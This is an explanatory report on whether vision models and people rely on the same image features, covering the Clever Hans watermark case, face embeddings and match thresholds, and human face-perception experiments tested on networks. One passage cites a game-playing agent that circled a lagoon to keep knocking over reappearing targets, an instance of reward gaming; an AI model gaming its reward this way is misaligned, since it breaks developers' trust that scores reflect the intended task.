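# Do vision models and humans rely on the same features, and why it matters for alignment

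## Features, representations and what it means to share them

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object or whether two photographs show the same person. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers compare these models with people, partly to understand human vision and partly to learn when the models will fail. The comparison is hard because a model and a person can agree about an image while using different information in it.

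For years, researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, to compare programs that recognise twenty kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two programs that both did well on it. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that gathers statistics about small patches of the image and draws a linear boundary between classes. The two scored almost the same on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a program ranks the true horse photographs above the rest, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

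The researchers then computed heatmaps, which divide a program's score for "horse" among the pixels. The network's largest shares fell on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often fell on a copyright tag in the lower left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the collection was crawled automatically from the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a watermark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag, the older classifier stopped recognising the horse, while the network's answer did not change. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier answered "horse".

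They call this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to count around 1900 but was responding to its questioners' unwitting movements.

Retellings tend to omit that the older classifier, which relied on the watermark, was not a neural network. But the neural network's answers for "aeroplane" depended partly on the strips of padding that made each image square, which were mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Retellings also tend to omit that the older classifier used the watermark to identify horses in only some images. In others, it responded to the horse and rider, or to the wooden hurdles of a show-jumping course.

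### Features, reliance and representations

A *feature* is a property of an image that a person or model can respond to, such as a copyright tag, the texture of fur, or the thickness of an eyebrow. *Feature reliance* is how much a person's or model's answers change when someone removes or alters the feature. By this measure, the older classifier relied heavily on the tag wherever there was one, and the network did not rely on it at all. The heatmap suggested that the tag might matter, but establishing reliance required testing it by erasing and pasting the tag.

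Psychologists have long worked the same way with people. *Psychophysics* measures how perception changes when an experimenter changes a stimulus in a controlled way. For instance, an experimenter might thicken the eyebrows in a portrait step by step and record when viewers stop recognising the sitter. The method transfers easily to models because it doesn't require access to the inside of the head.

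A *representation* is the pattern of activity that encodes an image, either the firing of many neurons in a brain or the list of numbers that a layer of a model produces. Researchers also call a recurring pattern within that activity a feature, but here it is called an *internal feature* to distinguish it from a property of the image. The distinction matters because a representation can contain information that never affects the answer. For example, a network might encode the colour of the sky in every photograph of a horse but still answer "horse" whatever that colour is.

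### Kinds of vision model

Three designs account for most of the research, including the *convolutional network* (CNN) and the *vision transformer*. A CNN applies the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer, so that early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

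A *vision-language model* is trained on images together with text, and it often contains a vision transformer or a CNN to process the images. CLIP, an influential early example from 2021, learned to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers.

### How a face recognition network decides

A face recognition network has to compare people who never appeared in its training data, so it learns a way of measuring faces rather than a list of names.

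Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained FaceNet, a CNN developed at Google, on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. The network turned each photograph into 128 numbers. Unless the numbers for the two matching photographs were closer together than those for the mismatched pair by a fixed margin, training adjusted the network to bring the matching pair closer and move the other person's photograph further away. The training set contained 100 to 200 million face images of about eight million people.

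Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, learned a representation of faces indirectly, by training a network as a classifier with one output for each person in the training set. The largest set they refined themselves had 85,000 people. They made the task harder by adding a fixed amount to the angle between each photograph and the centre of that person's cluster, which forces the clusters to tighten. After training, they discarded the output layer and kept the 512 numbers that had fed into it. The method is still in use, for example in *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026), which used an ArcFace network to recognise Brazilian politicians in compressed public video.

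The output list of numbers is the face's *embedding*. To compare two faces, the system scales each embedding to length 1, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products. The result is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

In this invented example, each embedding has three numbers instead of 512. The photograph on file has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two new photographs, A and B, have the embeddings (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0, 0.8).

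$$\text{file} \cdot A = 0 + 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 \qquad \text{file} \cdot B = 0.36 + 0 + 0 = 0.36$$

The operator also chooses a threshold. At 0.6, the system accepts A as a match and rejects B. At 0.3, it accepts both. Diano and colleagues use these two values to separate easy, middling and hard comparisons, and describe them as typical for ArcFace systems. FaceNet uses squared distance, where smaller values mean greater similarity. For embeddings of length 1, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the two measures carry the same information. On this scale, which runs from 0 to 4, A is at 0.72 and B is at 1.28. With the threshold of 1.1 from FaceNet's own illustration, the system would accept A and reject B.

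Whether two faces "match" depends on both the network and the threshold someone chose. A stricter threshold lets in fewer false matches but misses more true ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best system as of 30 March 2026 missed one true match in 500 on pairs of police mugshots when its threshold was set to allow one false match in a million. The report also describes a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union ran it at the default threshold of 80% and got false matches between 28 members of Congress and other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement.

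The training procedure rewards any property of the images that keeps one person's photographs together and other people's apart, and nothing in the arithmetic refers to eyes, noses or skin. The similarity score doesn't show which properties the model learned to use, so identifying them requires experiments.

Unlike a face network, an object classifier keeps its output layer, which gives one score for each kind of object on a fixed list, and those scores are the answer. Deng and colleagues call the classifier's problem closed-set, because it only needs to separate the classes it trained on, and the face network's problem open-set, because it needs distances that are still meaningful for people it didn't train on. The layers beneath a classifier's output still hold a representation, and researchers can compare two images there just as they compare two faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models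 for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) did this with the image-processing parts of vision-language models, using cosine similarity to decide whether two photographs showed the same person.

### Four claims in one phrase

"People and models use the same features" can mean at least four things: they give the same answers, they make the same errors, the same image properties cause their answers, or their representations have the same geometry.

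Suppose a person and a classifier each sort six photographs into horses and cars. The classifier responds only to copyright tags, which appear on the three photographs of horses but not on the three of cars. Both sort all six correctly, so they give the *same answers* and get the same accuracy score.

The six photographs can't show whether the person and the classifier make the *same errors*, because neither got any wrong. Suppose we add three more: a horse without a tag, a car with one, and a tagged horse in thick fog. The person gets only the foggy horse wrong, while the classifier gets that one right and the other two wrong, so they have no error in common. Real data needs more careful counting because some overlap occurs by chance. Two unrelated systems that are each right on 90% of images will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them by chance. Overlap can also be partial. *Convolutional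 neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways* (Hancock, Somai and Mileva, 2020) reports that people and commercial face recognition systems tended to find the same pairs difficult, but the systems declared matches that people would not.

Testing whether the *same features cause the answers* requires changing the image. Erasing the watermark tags makes the classifier fail on most of the horses but doesn't change the person's answers. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, call the properties that pass such a test "functional features", and they use the watermark example to argue that two systems can give the same answer without sharing these features. The claim that the same features cause the answers is the closest of the four to what most people mean by "using the same features", but testing it requires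 a separate experiment for each suspected feature.

*Representational geometry* is the set of distances between a system's representations of different images. Researchers use it because the raw numbers in two systems don't correspond. No neuron in a brain matches the 37th number in an embedding, and even two networks' embeddings can't be compared directly. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper, tested pairs of general-purpose models by using a face embedded by one model to search faces embedded by the other. The right person ranked first in fewer than 3% of searches. After the researchers fitted a simple mathematical map from one model's numbers to the other's, the figure rose to around 70%. The two models therefore shared much of their geometry, but in different coordinates. They didn't share enough for strict matching. At a threshold allowing one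 false match in a thousand, most pairs of models found fewer than 15% of the true matches.

Comparing distances avoids the need for such a map. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses the approach to compare networks with human brain scans, electrode recordings from macaques and human similarity judgments, asking in each case whether the two systems agree about which images are relatively alike. For the person and the tag classifier, the distances might look like this, with 0 for identical and 1 for as different as possible:

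| Pair of images | Person | Tag classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged horse and untagged horse | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tagged horse and tagged car | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Untagged horse and tagged car | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two systems agree on one pair out of three. On the original six photographs, where every horse had a tag and no car did, they agree almost entirely, and both put the horses in one cluster and the cars in another. Matching geometry is therefore weak evidence that two systems use the same features unless the images vary those features independently.

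### Representational alignment is not AI alignment

Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, define *representational alignment* as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Any two systems are aligned in this sense to the degree that they represent the same images in the same way. The term does not imply that agreement is good, and Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that greater alignment does not always make behaviour more similar.

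*AI alignment* means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some writers define it more broadly. The literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes it as a continuing process in which people and autonomous systems interact in ways that support many competing and changing human values. Both definitions concern what a system does and for whose purposes, which is a separate matter from whether it represents things as people do. For example, Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2008 comparison by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, which found that macaques and people represent pictures of objects similarly in a high-level visual area of the brain. This similarity doesn't imply that macaques pursue human goals.

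The term "representational alignment" has no settled meaning. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses it to refer to whether a model's internal workings match a set of expectations and preferences, which is closer to a check on AI alignment than to a comparison between two systems. This report keeps the narrower sense used by Muttenthaler and colleagues.

Alignment researchers care about the horse photographs because developers judge a system largely by its answers, and the answers did not show which feature produced them. Lapuschkin and colleagues list the watermark among concrete problems of AI safety, along with a game-playing agent that found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared.

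## How people recognise faces: the behavioural evidence

People can rarely say which features they used to recognise a friend. Psychologists therefore change the picture and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag. In *Face Recognition by Humans*, Sinha, Balas and colleagues (2006) collected nineteen findings about human face recognition, many from experiments of this kind, for engineers building face recognition systems. They warned that the findings did not form a coherent theory, which is still true twenty years later.

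Removing part of a face can also disturb other information tied to it, so a sharp drop in recognition doesn't always show which of the two people were relying on. If people still recognise the face, they may nonetheless use the missing part when it is there, because a face contains many clues to the same identity.

### How little of a face is enough

Yip and Sinha blurred photographs of familiar faces until each held no more information than a grid of 7 by 10 pixels. Viewers with no hint of whom to expect still recognised more than half of them. Performance reached its ceiling at 19 by 27 pixels. People therefore do not need fine detail to recognise a familiar face. Sinha and colleagues suspect that people use the overall arrangement of the face at such low resolutions, but they call it an open question which aspects matter.

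People recognise faces much less well from fine detail alone. When Graham Davies and colleagues reduced photographs to drawings of their contours, people recognised 47% of the drawings, compared with 90% of the original photographs. Yet a good cartoonist can make a face recognisable with only a few lines. Sinha and colleagues favour the explanation that a skilled artist's lines also record which areas of the face are light and which are dark. If so, swapping black and white should make an artist's drawing harder to recognise, as it does a photograph, and experiments have confirmed this.

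A photographic negative swaps light and dark but keeps every outline and distance the same, and a second reversal restores the picture exactly. Yet people find even famous faces very hard to recognise in negative, so outlines and distances can't be all they use. Negatives probably disrupt their use of *pigmentation*, meaning how the skin, brows and lips reflect light, since reversal did little harm on computer models of heads with uniform pigmentation. When experimenters built sets of faces that differed only in shape or only in pigmentation, people did about equally well with either.

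Pigmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, removed all surface texture from a human face and a macaque face and asked people which one they were seeing. Reversing the contrast still hurt performance, and did so more than when people sorted equally textureless camels and elephants. Because the faces had no pigmentation, reversal must have disrupted the shading. The task used only two faces, of different species, so it is only indirect evidence about how people tell one person from another.

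Colour matters mainly when shape is hard to see. People recognise blurred faces better in colour than in grey, probably because colour helps them find the edges of the eyes and the hairline. When experimenters gave the faces false colours, people recognised them as well as in their true colours, which suggests that they weren't relying on memory of the particular hue of someone's hair or skin.

### Which parts carry the decision

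Sadr and colleagues (2003), in *The role of eyebrows in face recognition*, tested a feature that researchers had mostly overlooked. They digitally erased either the eyebrows or the eyes from photographs of fifty celebrities, asked people to name the faces, and then showed them the originals. People recognised fewer faces without eyebrows than without eyes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that eyebrows are useful because they are large, stand out from the skin, stay visible at a distance and change less than the eyes and mouth as the face moves. However, erasing the eyebrows also leaves an unfamiliar bare brow, which may itself make a face harder to recognise.

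*The role of eyebrows in identifying faces with sunglasses* (Or, Ang and colleagues, 2026) used a more natural test. People studied 21 unfamiliar faces and then had to pick them out from 21 new ones. Some faces wore small sunglasses that left the eyebrows showing, and others wore large ones that covered them. Both kinds impaired memory, and leaving the eyebrows visible didn't significantly help. People even did worse when they had studied a face with its eyebrows covered and then saw it with the eyebrows showing. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that eyebrows contribute nothing, but the experiment limits what we can conclude from the celebrity result, which concerned faces that people already knew well, with the eyes in view.

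Erasing parts one at a time also requires the experimenter to guess which parts matter. The *bubbles* method avoids most of the guessing by showing a face through small windows in random places. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, used it with 45 students, who first learned ten faces by heart, each with a neutral and a happy expression. The researchers split every photograph into six layers, from coarse structure to fine detail. They kept the coarsest layer as a constant background and hid each of the others behind a grey mask with randomly placed holes. One group of students named the person, another judged the sex, and a third judged whether the face had an expression. The researchers adjusted the number of holes to keep each student at about 75% correct, and then computed a score for every location in every layer:

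$$P(\text{location}) = \frac{\text{trials with the location visible and a correct answer}}{\text{all trials with the location visible}}$$

A location that made no difference would score about 0.75, the overall score for the task. Locations that scored reliably higher helped people do the task.

The useful fine detail was in the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, in the eye on the left of the picture for sex, and in the mouth for expression. Students needed an average of 33 windows to name the person, 20 to judge the sex and 15 to judge the expression. All three groups saw the same faces, so a claim that people "rely on the eyes" is incomplete without the task.

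Bonnar and colleagues also ran the test on a computer program that used whichever regions varied most between the categories. Its maps only partly matched the human ones, so people were not simply looking wherever the faces differed most. However, because the method scores each location separately, it can't show whether the eyes and mouth helped independently or only in combination.

### Upside-down faces

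Upside-down faces are hard to recognise, but so are most things upside down, so this alone doesn't make faces special. *Looking at Upside-Down Faces* (Yin, 1969) compared faces with other things that people normally see one way up. Twenty-six volunteers studied a series of pictures, then looked at pairs of pictures and chose the one in each pair that they had seen before. There were twelve pairs of each kind in each orientation, so guessing would produce about six errors in each set of twelve.

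| Pictures | Average errors, upright | Average errors, inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| Stick figures in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 |

Faces went from the easiest kind of picture to the hardest when turned upside down. To test whether this happened only because the easiest upright pictures had the most to lose, Yin used drawings of faces and of period costumes. The costumes turned out to be easier in both orientations, but turning the pictures over added 1.34 errors for faces and 0.30 for costumes, so ease could not explain the difference.

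Yin also noticed that people who were good at remembering inverted houses, aeroplanes and stick figures tended to be good at remembering upright ones too. With faces, people who did better on inverted ones did worse on upright ones. The sample was small, but the pattern suggests that remembering upright and inverted faces requires different methods. Participants said they mostly remembered the pictures by looking for a distinguishing detail, but with upright faces they tried to form a general impression, which nobody reported managing with an inverted face.

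The Thatcher illusion, which Thompson described in 1980, provides similar evidence from a single photograph. If the eyes and mouth in a photograph of a face are turned over, the face looks more grotesque upright than when the whole picture is upside down (Araragi, Aotani and Kitaoka, 2012). Both versions contain the same pixels, so the difference must come from how people process an upright face.

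It is less clear whether this processing is reserved for faces. Diamond and Carey (1986) attributed the inversion effect to expertise, and Bartlett and Searcy (1993) cite evidence that dog experts have as much trouble with inverted dogs as with inverted faces. Yin's volunteers had spent their lives telling faces apart and probably very little time telling aeroplanes apart, so the original comparison can't separate expertise from face-specific processing. Duchaine and Yovel (2008), in *Face Recognition*, also describe an experiment in which inversion impaired judgments of body posture about as much as judgments of facial identity, though the effect on faces was unusually small. Jeon and colleagues chose camels and elephants as their comparison because these, like faces, have parts in a standard arrangement, but inversion still impaired performance on the face task far more.

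### Faces as wholes

The usual explanation is that people perceive an upright face as a whole, so how each part looks to them depends on the other parts. Psychologists call this *holistic processing* and measure it with several tasks besides inversion.

In 1987, Young and colleagues joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name one of the halves. People took much longer when the halves lined up to form a new face than when they were offset sideways. Both arrangements used the same halves, so the delay must have come from people being unable to ignore the half they didn't need. This *composite-face effect* disappeared when the pictures were upside down.

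In the *part-whole effect*, context helps recognition. Tanaka and Farah taught people a set of named faces and then tested them on single parts, such as a nose. People recognised the nose better in the face they had learned than on its own. They showed no such advantage with houses or upside-down faces. In a follow-up, moving the other parts of the face made the tested part harder to recognise.

Duchaine and Yovel describe another test, which starts from how well people match faces when they see only the left half or only the right. If the halves contribute independently, the accuracy for a whole face should be

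$$p(L) + p(R) - p(L)\,p(R)$$

If people recognise a face 50% of the time from each half alone, and the halves contribute independently, they should recognise the whole face 75% of the time. People did better than this with upright faces, but the advantage shrank or disappeared with inverted faces.

These experiments show that people don't process the parts of an upright face separately, but not what they do instead. *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing* (2024) quotes the psychologist Bruno Rossion, who defines holistic processing as integrating the features of a face into a single representation but concedes that most of the evidence shows only that the features are interdependent. *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces* (2025) contrasts two explanations. In the first, the visual system matches the face to a complete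 template. In the second, years of practice have taught people to spread their attention across the whole face, and they can't stop doing it.

Recent experiments have tested both accounts. *Holistic processing is modulated by the probability that parts contain task-congruent information* (2023) varied how often the half that people were supposed to ignore contained misleading information, and the strength of holistic processing changed with it. A habit of attention explains this more easily than a fixed template does. Earlier work by Taubert and Alais seemed to favour a template. They moved the halves of composite faces apart vertically, and the effect survived a gap of a quarter of the face's width but not one of half its width. They argued that the wider gap made the face biologically implausible. *Breakdown of holistic face processing with vertical displacement* (2026) instead concludes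 that the effect breaks down because the halves no longer group as one object.

If the tasks all measured one ability, people who showed a strong effect on one should show strong effects on the others. In *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026) gave 202 young adults in Britain and Malaysia the inversion, part-whole and composite tasks and a standard test of face memory. The group as a whole showed all three effects. Face memory correlated with the size of the inversion effect (0.39) and the part-whole effect (0.31), but hardly at all with the composite effect (0.08). The composite effect was also unrelated to the other two. Adjusting for how well each person remembered cars made little difference.

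Unreliable measurement might explain some of this, because a noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything. But the composite effect was about as reliable as the part-whole effect, which did predict face memory. "Holistic processing" therefore seems to cover at least two different things. Many researchers treat the composite task as especially direct evidence of holistic processing, yet it appears to have little to do with how well people remember faces. The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 15% of the variation in face memory.

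### Whether distances between the parts explain recognition

There is strong evidence, at least for familiar faces, against a popular explanation for all of this, which is that people recognise individuals by small differences in the spacing of their features. Every face has two eyes above a nose above a mouth, so spacing could be what distinguishes one from another. This is the most precise of three meanings of "configural processing", which can also mean detecting the basic layout of a face or fusing its parts into a whole. Sandford and Burton (2014), in *Tolerance for distorted faces*, complain that researchers often fail to specify which they mean.

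People recognise celebrities just as well in photographs squeezed to 25% of their original width. Discover magazine reports later work by Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues in which compression of up to 80%, in either direction, made almost no difference to recognition. Squeezing a face to a quarter of its width divides the ratio of eye separation to nose length by four. It preserves only the ratios between distances in the same direction, such as eye separation and mouth width. Sinha and colleagues suggest that people may rely on these preserved ratios.

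Sandford and Burton tested whether people know the proportions of familiar faces. They stretched or squashed photographs at random and asked thirty British students to drag each one back to its correct shape. If people store the facial distances of friends and celebrities, they should find this easier with familiar faces. The students' proportions were off by an average of 13.4% for British celebrities and 11.9% for Australian celebrities they didn't know. In a second experiment, the errors were 8.3% and 8.2%, compared with 5.7% for plain squares. Another group corrected familiar company logos more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so the task could detect stored proportions.

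One objection to these experiments is that people might mentally undo the distortion before comparing distances, in which case squeezing a photograph proves little. Another is that dragging a window with a mouse may not draw on the knowledge people use to recognise faces. Noyes and Jenkins offer some support for mental correction. Photographs taken from 32 centimetres show different facial proportions from those taken from 2.7 metres, and this made it harder for people to match photographs of strangers. Restoring cues to the camera's distance reduced this difficulty. But people matched familiar faces accurately at either distance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that learning a face means learning its measurements.

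The inversion effect is weaker evidence for the role of distances than it once seemed. Freire and colleagues made some pairs of faces that differed only in the spacing of their parts, and others that differed only in the parts themselves. Turning the faces upside down made changes in spacing much harder to spot, but had less effect on changes in the parts. Duchaine and Yovel point out that the two tasks were not equally difficult and that the swapped parts also differed in brightness and contrast, which people can see either way up. When researchers matched the difficulty and changed only the shape of the parts, inversion impaired judgments of spacing and shape about equally. People with *developmental prosopagnosia*, a severe lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, also struggle with both.

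Burton, Schweinberger and colleagues (2015), in *Arguments Against a Configural Processing Account of Familiar Face Recognition*, add that changes unrelated to spacing do impair recognition, and that surface texture tends to reveal more about identity than shape. They conclude that spacing is remarkably unimportant for recognising familiar people. This doesn't rule out a broader role for the arrangement of facial features. Collishaw and Hole, in *Featural and configurational processes in the recognition of faces of different familiarity*, blurred, inverted and scrambled faces, separately and in combination, and concluded that people recognise faces by two routes, one using the parts and the other using their arrangement.

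### Face space

Another way to describe what people store is *face space*, an imagined space in which every face is a point and similar faces lie close together. In one version, the visual system records how each face departs from an average face at the centre. Experimenters can move a face along the line through that average:

$$\text{new face} = \text{average} + k\,(\text{face} - \text{average})$$

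Suppose that the average eyebrow is 10 millimetres thick and someone's is 13. Setting *k* to 1.5 gives a caricature with an eyebrow 14.5 millimetres thick, and setting it to −1 gives an "anti-face" with an eyebrow 7 millimetres thick, which is 3 millimetres thinner than average instead of 3 millimetres thicker.

People recognise caricatures at least as well as accurate pictures, and sometimes better, especially when the image is a line drawing or appears only briefly. Many researchers took this as evidence that the brain stores faces as departures from an average. But exaggerating a face also moves it away from the crowded middle of face space, where there are more faces to confuse it with, and this would help even if the brain stored plain coordinates. In *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, Rhodes and colleagues separated the two explanations by also distorting faces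 sideways, off the line that runs from the average through the original face. If the brain stores departures from the average, recognition should depend on how far the distorted face lies from that line or from the average, whereas if it stores plain coordinates, recognition should depend on the size of the distortion and how distinctive the face is. The results favoured plain coordinates for famous faces, newly learned faces and simple shapes.

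Aftereffects are better evidence that the brain codes faces relative to an average. After someone stares at an anti-face, the average face briefly looks like the original person. The effect survives changes in the size and orientation of the picture, so it can't come from fatigue in cells that respond to one small patch of the image. It also shifts perception in a specific direction, from the anti-face through the average and towards the original face. Sinha and colleagues consider this strong evidence for coding relative to an average. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to explain the caricature and aftereffect results, although both fit the general idea of a space of faces.

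### Familiar faces, strangers and differences between people

Many of the most impressive results above come from studies of celebrity faces, and people are much worse at recognising strangers. Burton and colleagues showed people poor-quality surveillance video and found that they recognised familiar colleagues far better than people they had rarely met. Hiding the face made recognition much worse, while hiding the body or walk made little difference. Police officers with long forensic experience also did poorly unless they knew the person, so general practice with faces evidently doesn't make up for not knowing a particular face.

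Sandford and Burton suggest that getting to know a face means learning how much it varies. Changes in lighting, expression, age and camera can make two photographs of one person differ more than photographs of two different people. People learn which differences to ignore by seeing a friend in hundreds of conditions, and they can't learn this from a single photograph of a stranger. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should measure their systems against how well people recognise familiar faces, and that matching human performance with strangers is a much more modest goal.

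Experience also matters for whole groups of faces. In the *other-race effect*, people have more trouble recognising faces from racial groups other than their own. To establish this, researchers need to show that at least two groups each recognise faces from their own group better, because a difference in only one group could mean that one set of faces is harder. The usual explanation is that people learn which features vary most among the faces around them, though motivation and attention may also contribute. Utz and Carbon (2026), in *Impaired configural processing for other-race faces revealed by the Thatcher illusion*, trace part of the difficulty to poorer processing of how features are arranged in other-race faces.

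People of the same background also differ widely in how well they recognise faces. In Leong and colleagues' study, participants in both countries averaged about 61 out of 72 on a memory test with faces of their own race, with a standard deviation of about 8. People with prosopagnosia fall below the ordinary range, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, fall above it.

"The human strategy" is usually an average across people who may use different strategies. The bubbles maps, for instance, combine results from fifteen students per task. If some students relied on the eyes and others on the mouth, the combined map could highlight both, and a model that matched it perfectly might still not resemble any of them.

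## Face recognition networks given the same tests as people

Most of the psychologists' face tests work on a network with few changes. The experimenter runs the pictures through the network and treats the distance between two embeddings as the equivalent of a person's judgment of how different the faces are. The experimenter can also choose every face in the network's training set, which nobody could do with the faces a child sees. Researchers have used this to compare networks with people and to test whether practice with faces could explain how people behave.

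### Upside-down and other-race faces

A network shows an inversion effect if, like Yin's volunteers, it has more trouble recognising faces than other things when pictures are turned upside down. In *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in VGG-Face, a CNN trained only on faces to identify 2,622 people. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new one, to recognise thirty other people and thirty individual cups. Turning the test photographs upside down reduced accuracy more for faces than for cups.

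Tian and colleagues repeated the test on AlexNet, a CNN trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, to check whether upside-down faces are harder than upside-down cups for any network. AlexNet learns by the same method as VGG-Face but never has to tell one person from another. It showed no extra difficulty with inverted faces. Because AlexNet also has fewer layers than VGG-Face, the researchers then tested an AlexNet trained on faces and a network of VGG-Face's design trained on objects. Only the face-trained network showed the effect, so the effect came from the training rather than the design.

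Networks trained on objects have usually seen fewer faces than face recognition networks, as well as being trained on a different task. To separate these factors, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, trained a CNN to recognise objects and to detect faces as a single category, using as many faces as they gave their face recognition network. This CNN showed neither an inversion effect nor an other-race effect, while the face recognition network, which had learned to tell individuals apart, showed both. A CNN trained to tell cars apart had trouble with upside-down cars, and CNNs trained on upside-down faces did better with those than with upright ones. These results fit Diamond and Carey's view that the inversion effect comes from expertise.

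The contrast between kinds of training is less clear in the wider literature. Van Dyck and Gruber's (2022) review, *Modeling biological face recognition with deep convolutional neural networks*, cites weaker inversion effects in networks that only detect faces and in object classifiers whose training photographs happened to include faces.

Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied how much practice networks got at recognizing faces. They trained 1,224 networks on White adult faces, using from 2 to 1,000 people and from 1 to 300 photographs of each. They then tested each network on pairs of new faces. The score is the chance that a network places a random matching pair closer together than a random mismatched pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the average gaps in this score.

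| Photographs in training | White faces minus Asian faces | Upright minus inverted (White faces) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 10–99 | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| 100–999 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.175 | 0.180 |

The gaps grew because the networks improved steeply on upright White faces and much less on everything else. Scores on inverted faces levelled off while still low. A similar gap opened between adult and infant faces. Among networks trained on 10,000 photographs, there was no clear difference between training on 50 people with 200 photographs each and training on 1,000 people with 10 each.

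All the networks here were trained on White faces, but demonstrating an other-race effect also requires networks trained on faces of another race. Guy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on Asian faces did better on Asian faces. They also cite Akbari and Dobs, who greatly reduced the effect by training networks on faces from both groups.

People show similar patterns. The inversion effect grows during childhood, mostly because children get better at recognising upright faces. Asian children adopted early by European families grew up to recognise White faces at least as well as Asian ones.

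Networks also show a version of the Thatcher illusion. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, measured the distance *d* between a network's representations of a normal face and of the same face with its eyes and mouth turned over. They did this with both pictures upright and again with both upside down, and combined the results:

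$$\text{Thatcher index} = \frac{d_{\text{upright}} - d_{\text{inverted}}}{d_{\text{upright}} + d_{\text{inverted}}}$$

If the distances were 0.6 and 0.4, the index would be 0.2. People's ratings give a positive index because the change is more obvious in an upright face. Raw pixels give exactly zero because turning both pictures upside down doesn't change the pixel differences between them. In VGG-Face, the index rose through the layers and stayed high. In a network of the same design trained on objects, it was positive in some middle layers and slightly negative by the end. An untrained network showed no effect.

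A network can match a human effect and still make mistakes that people don't. In Tian and colleagues' test, VGG-Face labelled 83% of the upside-down faces as cups. People have trouble telling whose face is upside down, but they don't mistake it for a cup. Tian and colleagues take this result as support for an old hypothesis that people process inverted faces with their general machinery for objects. But VGG-Face had trained only on faces, so it may simply have lumped together everything that wasn't an upright face. In one late layer, its representations of the thirty cups were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.27 for thirty upright faces. Its representations of the inverted faces were also very similar to each other (0.84).

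### Features that change who a face appears to be

The inversion and other-race effects show which faces are hard to recognize, but don't directly show which features a network uses. To study those features, Naphtali Abudarham and Galit Yovel at Tel Aviv University first identified the ones people use.

The researchers showed volunteers pairs of faces and asked them to compare each pair on twenty features, such as which face had the thicker lips or the larger nose. Some pairs showed both faces from the same angle and others from different angles. They ranked the features by how sensitive people were to differences in them. People were good at judging differences in hair, lip thickness, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, even across angles. They were poor at judging differences in the distance between the eyes, the proportions of the face, the size of the mouth and the shape of the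 nose.

Abudarham and Yovel then edited photographs, replacing some features with those of other faces. After they replaced four or five of the features that people were good at judging, nobody recognised any of the celebrities they tested. When they did the same with strangers' faces, people thought the edited and original photographs showed different people. Replacing five of the other features left George Clooney recognisable. The researchers therefore call the first set *critical features* and the second *non-critical*. This division agrees with two earlier findings about familiar faces, that eyebrows matter a good deal and that spacing matters very little.

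In 2021, Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel, in *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, gave the edited faces to networks. For each of 25 people, they took a reference photograph and measured its distance from four others:

- another photograph of the same person;
- that second photograph with its non-critical features changed;
- that second photograph with its critical features changed;
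- a photograph of somebody else.

People who rated the same pictures found the face with changed critical features as unlike the reference as a stranger's face. The two kinds of edit changed the pixels by similar amounts, so people weren't just responding to the larger edit.

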